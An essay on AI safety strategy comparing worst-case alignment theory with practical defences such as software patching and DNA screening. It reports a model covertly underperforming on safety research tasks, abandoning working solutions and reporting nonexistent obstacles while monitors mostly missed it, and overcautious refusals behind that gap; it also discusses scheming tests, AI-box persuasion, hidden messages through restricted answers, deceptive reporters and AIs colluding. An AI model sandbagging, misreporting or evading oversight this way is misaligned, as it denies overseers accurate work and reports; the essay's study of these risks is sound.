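Soares and Fallenstein began with idealised reasoners because that approach had worked for chess, and they wanted a similar foundation for intelligence in general. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a perfect player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers learned from the idea what a practical chess program should approximate.

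One starting point was an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It receives a sequence of 0s and 1s and weights every computer program that could be producing it. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*n*, so simpler explanations count for more, and the predictor drops any program that gets a digit wrong. It would need unlimited computing power. It also stands outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI runs on hardware inside that world. One open problem in the programme was how to describe ideal learning for a reasoner inside its own environment. Others included how a reasoner should judge mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

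Researchers can study an unlimited reasoner without forecasting near-omnipotent AI, just as Shannon described a perfect chess player without expecting anyone to build one. The work on unproved claims even concerns a limit on reasoners, because one with endless time could simply look for the proofs. The programme depended instead on a theory of ideal reasoners applying to the systems people eventually built. This was a gamble, and MIRI acknowledged in its summary of the agenda that little was known about how those systems would work.

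The programme produced theory. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers on subjects such as decision theory, learning human values, and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it). MIRI researchers later published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. But in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute's chief executive wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what aligning smarter-than-human AI would require.

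The update also explains why MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research. In 2017 MIRI had shifted its main effort to projects that involved more engineering, and by December 2020 Soares thought that push had "largely failed". He was judging only those newer projects, and MIRI continued to support its earlier work on agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2023 its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) repeated that alignment research had gone far too slowly, though it still supported some.

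So MIRI concluded that the problem it had studied would arise before it was solved, not that it would never arise. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote as if smarter-than-human AI were probably decades away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for human-level general AI was nine years. Slow theoretical work is much easier to justify with decades left than with nine years.

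### A superintelligence that only answers questions

Other early researchers asked whether people could safely use a superintelligence by locking it up. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers an AI that can act only by exchanging text messages with people. The paper describes this oracle as enormously persuasive, like a committee of brilliant, convincing people who think at high speed and cooperate perfectly. As evidence that an AI could talk its way out, the paper cites role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played the AI and other people guarded it. He persuaded the guard to release him in three of five attempts, although each guard stood to win $10 by refusing.

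The paper nonetheless rejects the conclusion that boxes are pointless. It argues that a good box leaves persuasion as the only way out, and that even a superintelligence can't break down a wall without limbs. This argument depends on limits to what the system can do, even though the paper places almost no limits on its intelligence.

It also proposes restricting the oracle's answers to yes, no or undetermined. Each answer then carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the oracle would need more than 600 answers to pass on a hidden message of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. If it could give probabilities to three significant figures, each answer would carry about 10 bits and 100 answers would be enough. Another proposal is to ask only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, then check a random sample of the replies. If people checked 1,000 replies and found no errors,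 they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%, but an oracle that lied only once, at a crucial moment, would probably pass.

The paper's advice on where to direct further research has held up less well. It argued that studying how to restrict an AI physically or catch it misbehaving would probably bring only minor gains, because people already had a good idea of how to do the first and methods for the second were too uncertain to rely on. It concluded that the main hope lay in controlling the AI's motives. One method for catching misbehaviour is the honeypot, in which testers give an AI a tempting opportunity to break the rules and see what it does. The paper considered honeypots almost useless against a superintelligence, though important earlier in development. Developers have since spent years in that earlier stage, connecting their models to the internet rather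 than sealing them in bunkers, and research on catching misbehaviour would have been useful throughout. The assumption of a very powerful AI fairly clearly led the paper to steer people away from practical work, although nobody can tell how many researchers took the advice.

### When one counterexample is enough

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, judged proposals by the worst case. One researcher would propose a way to train a safe AI, and another would try to describe a plausible situation in which the method would fail. If they found one, they discarded or repaired the proposal, even if they thought it would usually work.

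The centre applied this method to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check. In its 2021 example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know about the theft while the owners see nothing wrong.

A natural proposal is to train a second system, a reporter, to read the first AI's internal state and answer questions about the diamond. The trainers reward correct answers in cases where they know the truth. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. It answers correctly throughout training, then reports that the diamond is safe when the owners are looking at the thief's picture. The trainers might respond by penalising complicated reporters, hoping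 that honesty is simpler than imitating a person. This also fails if translating the AI's knowledge is more complicated than predicting what a person would think, which could happen if the AI represents the world very differently from people.

None of these steps requires a near-omnipotent AI. The AI only has to know something that its owners can't verify, which may already be true of a program that understands a large body of code better than its users do. The strong assumption is about training: the researchers presume it will produce the bad reporter whenever they can't rule that out. A method that works 90% of the time therefore fails their test, as does one that works 1% of the time. That is acceptable for researchers looking for a method that always works, but a developer choosing among imperfect methods should care a great deal about the difference.

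Soares thought even this approach was too optimistic. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. In a 2022 essay on research plans that he thought missed the hard parts of alignment, he argued that after such a turn the AI might think in concepts the reporter couldn't interpret, and that a reporter capable enough to interpret them would itself be hard to keep honest. How demanding a worst case is therefore depends on what people consider plausible.

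### What "The Alignment Trap" proves

Worst-case reasoning can also lead to the conclusion that safety is impossible. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, presents five mathematical arguments that nobody can build a highly capable AI and guarantee its safety. The strongest concerns the difficulty of checking whether an AI is safe. An AI could read in true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula and do harm only if those values make the formula false. This AI is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values. A fast method for checking the safety of any AI could therefore also check whether any formula is always true, and most computer scientists believe no fast method for that exists. In technical terms, the safety-checking problem is coNP-complete.

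If most computer scientists are right, this rules out a fast checker that works on every possible AI, but it doesn't show that any particular AI is hard to check. The same difficulty applies to ordinary software, yet as Yao notes, engineers have verified hardware and software for decades. They do so partly by choosing designs they can verify, and AI developers could try to do the same. Yao suggests building systems that are safe by construction as one way forward.

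Yao extends the result to systems that may make occasional errors, but only if the permitted error rate is below the smallest possible non-zero rate. For a system with *m* true-or-false inputs and equally likely combinations, that smallest rate is 2^−*m*. At 30 inputs it is about one in a billion, the standard that Yao expects society to demand of powerful AI. At 100 inputs it is less than one in 10³⁰. The error rates that the proof covers therefore fall further below the one-in-a-billion standard as systems become more complex, although Yao claims that the proof covers this standard for any sufficiently complex system. Testers who tried 3 billion random inputs without a failure could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a billion. That is a lot of tests, but the number needed does not grow with *m*.

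Another of the five arguments is that safe systems make up a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen system would have zero probability of being safe. This can't be true in general. If a neural network always returns a harmless answer, with some margin to spare, then every network with nearly the same parameters is also safe. Yao offers as support an experiment with 50,000 random policies of a simpler kind, but 186 of them (0.372%) met a safety threshold. If safe policies had measure zero, the expected number would be zero.

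Yao expects readers to object that problems that are hard in the worst case are often easy in practice. Yao's reply is essentially Shlegeris's argument that a misaligned AI will search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a sound reason not to rely on random tests. But the proof is about the worst system that anyone could submit to a checker. The AI can choose the worst input to a particular system, but designers have a say in which system they build.

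An AI with no better methods than the checker's would also struggle to find a harmful input, which in Yao's construction means finding values that make the formula false. The flaw therefore matters mainly if the AI is vastly more able than the checker or planted the flaw itself. Yao considers planted flaws in the form of a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can open, and an AI that helps to write its successor might leave one. Developers would then have good reason to refuse any design they couldn't check. Yao's defence of worst-case analysis answers people who trust average results, but it doesn't show that safety is impossible.

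### Planning for the next few steps

Google DeepMind has explicitly declined to plan for AI with unlimited ability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no reason why AI should stop at the human level and find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. But they assume that general ability will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They conclude that their approach only has to handle abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, rather than arbitrarily capable AI, and that they can correct it as they learn more.

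"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" plans for AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It also leaves out theoretical research that could take many years. The paper acknowledges that such research might eventually provide greater safety, but focuses on measures that developers can apply at short notice if powerful AI arrives soon.

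The plan still covers the case where training fails to produce an aligned model. Its second line of defence is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and restricting what it can access. This resembles the oracle researchers' box, adapted to a system that people want to use.

Shah and colleagues also say their assumption matters because safety margins have to be wider when progress is less predictable, and adequate protection would be impractical if progress were completely unpredictable. Their approach can tolerate sudden improvements only if these are rare, not too large and confined to a narrow skill. They cite as evidence a study that predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on individual tasks are more erratic, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing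 to more than 90% correct in one step. The two they describe each involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more.

An error of 20 points could be the difference between an AI that fails at most attempted cyberattacks and one that succeeds at most of them. Progress that is smooth relative to computing power and research effort can also be very fast in calendar time, since AI that does research adds to the effort. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that nobody can safely delegate such work to a highly intelligent system that has reasons to deceive its programmers. DeepMind's approach avoids the work of preparing for unlimited ability, but it needs AI that people can trust with safety research.

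### How many researchers were diverted?

Agent foundations seems to have taken up very little of the field, judging by the available numbers. Soares estimated that 3 to 6 people were doing MIRI-style work on the foundations of minds. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay that also argues that alignment is neglected, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. If both figures are about right, the share was 1% to 2%, and moving all those people to practical defences would have enlarged the rest of the field by about 2% at most.

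That calculation is crude because Soares's figure was informal, the two estimates may not refer to the same date, and neither covers other worst-case research, such as the Alignment Research Center's. Measuring the diversion properly would require a breakdown of people and money by research agenda. It would also matter who the researchers were, because a few unusually talented mathematicians might have achieved a lot elsewhere, or might have had little interest in patching software.

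Working on these problems also meant giving up less in 2014 than it would now. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose problems that few others were studying and that ordinary AI research might not solve. They left out program verification, for example, because an active community was already working on it. Researchers also had no models like today's on which to test practical safeguards.

Soares had the opposite complaint, that research was neglecting the hard problem. He thought most new alignment researchers were studying quirks of current systems that had little to do with it, or hoping that a property such as truthfulness would survive the sharp left turn without explaining why it should. He compared the field to a pandemic-preparedness effort that ignored the true disaster scenarios and encouraged people to eat healthily. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what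 happens inside a model, and wanted more of it. He also warned that he had invented most of the essay's conversations with other researchers and had probably misunderstood some of their proposals.

Researchers might drift towards easier problems because experiments on existing models give quick results. But whether the problems Soares favours are the right ones depends largely on whether the sharp left turn will happen. If alignment and ability improve together, developers need much of the work he dismisses. He also said that his view doesn't predict much more advance evidence than people already have, so the behaviour of today's models, good or bad, is not strong evidence for or against it.

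### Which feared problems have appeared?

Some problems that once sounded far-fetched have appeared in AI that is far from omnipotent. Soares and Fallenstein predicted in 2014 that superintelligent systems would by default have incentives to deceive their operators. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests, run with the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which several leading models of 2025 deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. The testers designed these situations to simulate future risks, so the results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

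In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the user. During everyday work, staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that didn't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that checking for such sabotage had seemed rather silly and paranoid.

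OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra performs differently on safety research by giving it pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The researchers changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

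OpenAI then removed some of Astra's attempts to see what explained the gap of 6 percentage points. The gap was still 5 points without the open refusals, and 4.7 without the attempts in which Astra's written reasoning included a decision to hold back help. It fell to 0.75 points only when the researchers also removed every attempt in which that reasoning expressed a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. According to IT之家, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

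People disagreed about how sinister this was. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to evade safeguards. Neel Nanda, a co-author of DeepMind's safety approach, replied that an aligned model would just have said it didn't want to help. Both can be right, since a model can have an understandable reason for reluctance and still mislead the people who depend on it.

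The episode supports DeepMind's approach in one way, because people found the problem by using the model and then confirmed it with an experiment. One project had been stuck for days until researchers switched to a different model. But OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the behaviour affected the work that DeepMind hopes to hand over to AI. The fear that AI might quietly weaken safety research was therefore justified, though the AI didn't need extraordinary power to do so. It is harder to learn from cases like this whether more capable systems would hide such behaviour better, because people only hear about the cases that somebody caught.

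### Waste or unused insurance

Research on near-omnipotent AI would be a waste if, given what people knew when they paid for it, the same money or labour could have prevented more expected harm elsewhere. It wouldn't be a waste just because such AI never arrived, just as fire insurance isn't a waste because the house never burns down. For the imaginary funder, the comparison depended on how likely near-omnipotent AI was, how bad it would be, and how much the theory would help.

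The easiest question to investigate is whether a research programme's results would be useful even in the situation it was meant for. If not, the programme is like an insurance policy that could never pay out, which is a bad purchase however likely the fire. Evidence of this would include a proof that the programme's central problem has no solution, or a finding that its results don't apply to any AI that people can build. Evidence that simpler work had offered the same protection sooner would also count against the programme. Failure alone would not, because a project with a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe will probably fail but may still be an excellent investment.

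Timing is the main weakness of agent foundations by this standard. Soares estimated in 2022 that at the previous decade's rate of progress, such research would take about a century to yield an understanding of minds sufficient to align them. Anyone who accepted both that estimate and MIRI's median forecast of nine years would have expected the research to succeed decades too late. Soares suggested that the outcome might be different with 50 researchers instead of 3 to 6. If progress rose in proportion to their number, which is an optimistic assumption, a century's work would take 6 to 12 years. On those figures, it made little sense to keep the programme at its existing size as the main defence, but there was a case for expanding it as well as for closing it.

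DeepMind's decision to leave out long-term theory needs the same scrutiny. A sudden jump in ability across many kinds of task, without a matching increase in computing power or research effort, would show that DeepMind was wrong to assume continuous progress. By then it might be too late to start work on the theory. Researchers could make both bets easier to judge by stating in advance what result they expect, when they expect it, and what evidence would persuade them to stop.

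## Which practical defences are neglected?

The funder's alternative to theory was to pay for software repairs, which are clearly underfunded. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, put web servers at risk of takeover by attackers. The foundation that supports PHP had one full-time employee. Critics have also long accused governments of spending too little on preventing pandemics. It is much less clear that a belief in near-omnipotent AI caused either shortage.

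### Central control or widespread defence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a dilemma for policymakers. If a superintelligent AI might escape human control, it is safer for only a few organisations to have powerful AI, because governments can watch a handful of developers. But if the main danger is people using AI for terrorism, cyberattacks or exploitation, spreading it widely is safer because many people can then use it to defend themselves. Each policy makes the other danger worse, since concentrating AI gives a few companies more power over everyone else, and releasing it openly might put a system that nobody can control into the world.

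They don't expect a compromise between the two to work, and they distrust attempts to settle the matter with probabilities. Instead they recommend resilience, and they sort the proposals for it into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to make good policy, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government
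- direct defences, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers to use AI defensively
- encouraging competition, releasing models openly and dividing oversight among several regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor call everything in the first three groups "no regret" policies, because they would help however capable AI becomes. They advise governments to pursue the measures in the last group cautiously and be ready to change course, because those measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

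"No regret" is a slight exaggeration, since money spent on an early-warning system can't also fund theory. But a government that feared near-omnipotent AI could adopt most of this list without making its own worst case worse. Software repair and checks on synthetic DNA orders are direct defences, and the two camps disagree about how much to spend on them, not about whether the work is dangerous.

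Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licences to build models, and bans on publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. They think governments couldn't enforce such limits for long, because the know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of products run on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them, much as the worms of the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on keeping AI scarce has few other defences if someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary trains its own.

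*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid AI progress, disputes this. The group argues that officials who suddenly wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that hardly anyone wants to ban open models while leaving companies alone. Most real proposals restrict companies or take the form of treaties, and the group thinks these would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk from misaligned AI.

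The banks show that concentration helps when a government needs to impose a rule quickly, and the Windows worms show that it hurts when something has already gone wrong. A country could need both to impose rules quickly and to limit the damage from failures, and the case for adapting to AI didn't originally require choosing between them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling which systems people build becomes harder as the number of developers grows. It proposes that societies complement restrictions by reducing the harm from AI that has already spread, helping people avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage.

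### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Before a software flaw stops being useful to attackers, someone has to find it, confirm it and report it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

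| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models identified a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the first row includes every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The reports to maintainers aren't all confirmed flaws either. Only 1,862 had gone through the outside firms, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, often because the maintainers had asked for them. Thousands of findings that the firms had confirmed were still waiting, although some were duplicates, so the backlog starts well before findings reach maintainers.

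Critics usually quote the lower figure of 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with the higher figure of 629 and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The higher figure also includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. Even 629 is only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

Progress on fixes had also slowed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculated that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings while the ledger's count of fixes rose by 15. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period. Anthropic counts a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase shows that the models' output contained a lot of repetition, which someone had to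 sort out. It doesn't support VulnCheck's suggestion that other people were finding the same flaws while the reports sat unread.

Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. At two weeks per flaw, a project that fixed its share one at a time would need 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90 days for which people usually keep a new flaw secret, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). This estimate is rough because many of the flaws are minor and the reports are unevenly spread, with 45 going to the cURL project alone.

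Many reports also overstate the danger. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In May, cURL's maintainer Daniel Stenberg spent hours checking five findings reported as "confirmed" and was left with one low-severity flaw. By late October, cURL was accepting reports of low- or medium-severity flaws only in public, because its maintainers could no longer handle so many in private.

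Checking flaws before reporting them seems to help a great deal. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search, which has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects. His team verifies each flaw and attaches evidence that the maintainers can reproduce, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, and his projects may be easier to deal with than Anthropic's 680. But the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that a funder would get more repairs by paying people to check findings than by paying for more searches.

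Organisations with their own engineers are coping better. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software up to October. The public ledger doesn't cover the flaws the partners found, so outsiders can't tell how many they have fixed. The measurable neglect is in widely used software that few people are paid to maintain.

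It is unclear how much these repairs matter. VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The firm takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the aim of the project. Either way, most patches probably prevent no attack, and the benefit comes from fixing a few flaws that would have been disastrous.

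### The PHP emergency

PHP had such a flaw. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up code. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats the fragment as complete. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that an attacker who sends the right request can use this mistake to run commands on the server. The maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024, but they didn't consider it urgent and debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions.

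Researchers at the security company Calif then used an AI model to help find a way to exploit it. A person chose where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004, according to a consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. PHP's maintainers received the first report on 1 August 2026, and a second team found the flaws independently later that month, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The fix came out on 21 October, 81 days after the first report.

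The flaw was no longer secret by then. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reported that someone had attacked one of Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October, and that a security firm had apparently published software containing the fix a few hours early. Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare as saying that it saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by that night. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch to go offline. London's Metropolitan Police took websites down as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice.

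Releasing a patch was also not enough to protect most servers. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). PHP's maintainers published limited fixes for some of these, but many site owners had to wait for their hosting company to act. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, so it doesn't show whether people have installed it.

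Yet there were few confirmed break-ins. The worst known campaign gained control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, including two at a US government-affiliated organisation, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. One reason there weren't more is a general-purpose defence called address space layout randomisation, which moves a program's code to a different place in memory each time the program starts. To run commands, an attacker has to work out where the code is, which is hard to do remotely. PHP installations also differ in version and extensions, so an attack designed for one server rarely worked on another.

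Shuffling memory is a tractable mitigation, though it doesn't remove any flaw. A planner who assumed near-omnipotent AI would have to treat it as worthless, because such an AI could learn any fact about a server's memory. But against the attackers of October 2026, it gave site owners time to patch. The episode also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about single points of failure. PHP became one because it was popular, without any restriction on who could use it, but the variety among installations limited the damage.

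Resilience also includes recovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that one version of the attack could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without running any commands there. A patch doesn't secure passwords that have already been stolen. The owner has to replace them and log everyone out, which is slow, tends to break things and is easy to skip once the emergency seems to be over.

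### How much time defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that a dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap and widely available. She called the time in between an adaptation buffer, and urged governments to use it to strengthen defences instead of trying to make it last forever.

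The PHP case gives a small measurement of such a buffer. Hacktron tested how well different models could adapt the attack to a new target. The most advanced models did it in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Criminals with only those open models therefore lacked an ability that others had, though Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best.

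PHP's maintainers took roughly a few months to release their fix, but that is far too little time to upgrade servers whose owners have ignored the problem for years. A buffer of that length is therefore most useful to people who have done the slow work, such as upgrades, before it begins.

Someone also has to hold the new ability back for a while, or there may be hardly any buffer. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to Glasswing's partners before the public. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild form of this logic, saying that having companies test models before release could help if it gives defenders more time. So resilience may need a little nonproliferation, as long as governments use the delay to prepare and don't rely on it as the defence itself.

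### Where to stop a biological attack

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same approach to biology. AI may make it easier to learn how to produce a dangerous virus, but an attacker still needs the materials, access to specialised equipment and the practical skill to use it. People learn much of this skill by doing the work and seldom write it down. Each requirement gives defenders a chance to intervene without restricting AI.

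Screening DNA orders restricts access to dangerous materials. Someone who wants to build a virus without a natural sample may try to order its DNA from a company that makes genetic sequences. A company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is before shipping. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest tracking who has access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to get past these defences with AI's help.

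Stronger defences at one step can make up for weakness at another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of working out what to do, a 20% chance of then getting the DNA, and a 10% chance of then producing a working virus. The overall chance is 1%. An AI that explained perfectly what to do would raise the first chance to 100% and double the overall chance to 2%. If better screening then cut the chance of getting the DNA to 5%, the overall chance would fall to 0.5%, lower than before the AI existed. But if the AI could also coach the attacker through the laboratory work and raise the chance of success there to 40%, the overall chance would return to 2%.

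Screening is therefore a good defence against an AI that knows a lot of biology, but a weaker one against an AI that can also replace years of practice. It also fails if the attacker can find a company that doesn't screen, which is why laws that require screening are important.

US rules on screening DNA orders have relied on conditions attached to research money. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders, but it placed no such condition on people who bought DNA with private money. In May 2025, the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the deadline passed that August without a new version. Closing such a gap would cost less than most AI policy and would also help against attackers who never use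 AI.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. This underrates the difference between a document and an AI that can keep answering questions about what went wrong. But their case for controlling materials doesn't depend on this claim, and it becomes stronger if AI makes more people able to attempt an attack.

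### Why these defences lack money

Belief in near-omnipotent AI doesn't appear to explain the neglect of PHP. If it did, the neglect should have begun or worsened as that belief gained influence, and there should be signs of money moving from practical defences to theory. The PHP Foundation relies on donations and grants, with unpaid board members and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. Companies that depend on PHP can use it without paying, so each has a reason to leave the funding to others. AI did make the shortage worse, but by adding to the workload. The project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, with no matching increase in people to review them.

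Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mostly blame weak government for the neglect. Resilience requires a legislature to fund it, agencies to coordinate, and hospitals, schools and power companies to change what they do. They argue that decades of accumulating procedures and vetoes have made this very difficult in the United States. Restricting AI companies is easier, because a president can do much of it alone and the burden falls on the firms that created the risk.

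They also mention that people who fear superintelligence and people who don't both support legal protection for safety researchers and transparency requirements, yet as of May 2026 the federal government had taken no concrete action on either. This counts heavily against the capability assumption as the main cause of the neglect. If disagreement about AI's abilities were the obstacle, the policies both groups support should have gone ahead.

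The assumption might still divert attention from less extreme futures. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) observes that much strategic thinking about AI has focused on extremes. He wants more attention given to the many possibilities in between, where AI accidents are common and damaging but none is a global catastrophe, and where countries that recover quickly gain an advantage over their rivals. However, one of the extremes he describes is a future of abundance, so the people neglecting ordinary accidents include optimists who expect AI to solve most problems as well as pessimists who expect it to kill everyone.

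Figures for staff and spending are patchy, and they don't show theory crowding out everything else. When Narayanan and Kapoor complained that safety research concentrated on dangerous capabilities, the AI Futures Project replied that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least 10 to 1 at major AI conferences. It added that Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024. The group estimated that all companies together employed about 125 alignment researchers. That estimate relies on an old projection of 500 alignment researchers worldwide by 2025 and assumes that a quarter worked in companies, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

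These numbers weaken the idea that worst-case research has taken up the field's resources, but they don't show that practical defences are well funded. Research on bias in hiring software, for example, is neither worst-case research nor a practical defence like patching PHP or screening DNA. A proper test would compare annual spending on software maintenance and biosecurity with annual spending on theory.

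Glasswing's launch budget included up to 25 times as much in credits for using Anthropic's model as in donations to open-source organisations. Credits aren't cash, and people can use them to write patches as well as to find flaws. Still, the budget favoured computing power over money for maintainers, whose time has turned out to be scarcer.

Glasswing also suggests that expecting very capable AI can attract money to practical defences. Anthropic started the project because it expected models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview to become common. A company that expected AI to be no more capable than the previous year's models would have had less reason to hurry. Assuming near-omnipotent AI does harm when it persuades someone that a defence is pointless. The clearest evidence of that harm would be a funder who turned down a good repair or screening project because they believed AI would eventually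 get around it.

### If AI improves itself

The AI Futures Project does think AI will eventually get around such defences. In 2025, it expected AI to begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, with each generation helping to build a better one. The resulting models would be so capable that any calculation based on what AI can't do would be irrelevant.

The computer scientist James Mickens joked that all security threats are either Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, or not-Mossad. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal, but nothing will save a person Mossad has decided to kill. The group uses this joke to argue that patches and monitoring are like the good password, and that the only sensible plan is to avoid making a superintelligent enemy. It also rejects the hope that defenders' AI will keep up with attackers' AI, because if both are misaligned, they may ignore the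 people they work for and make a deal with each other.

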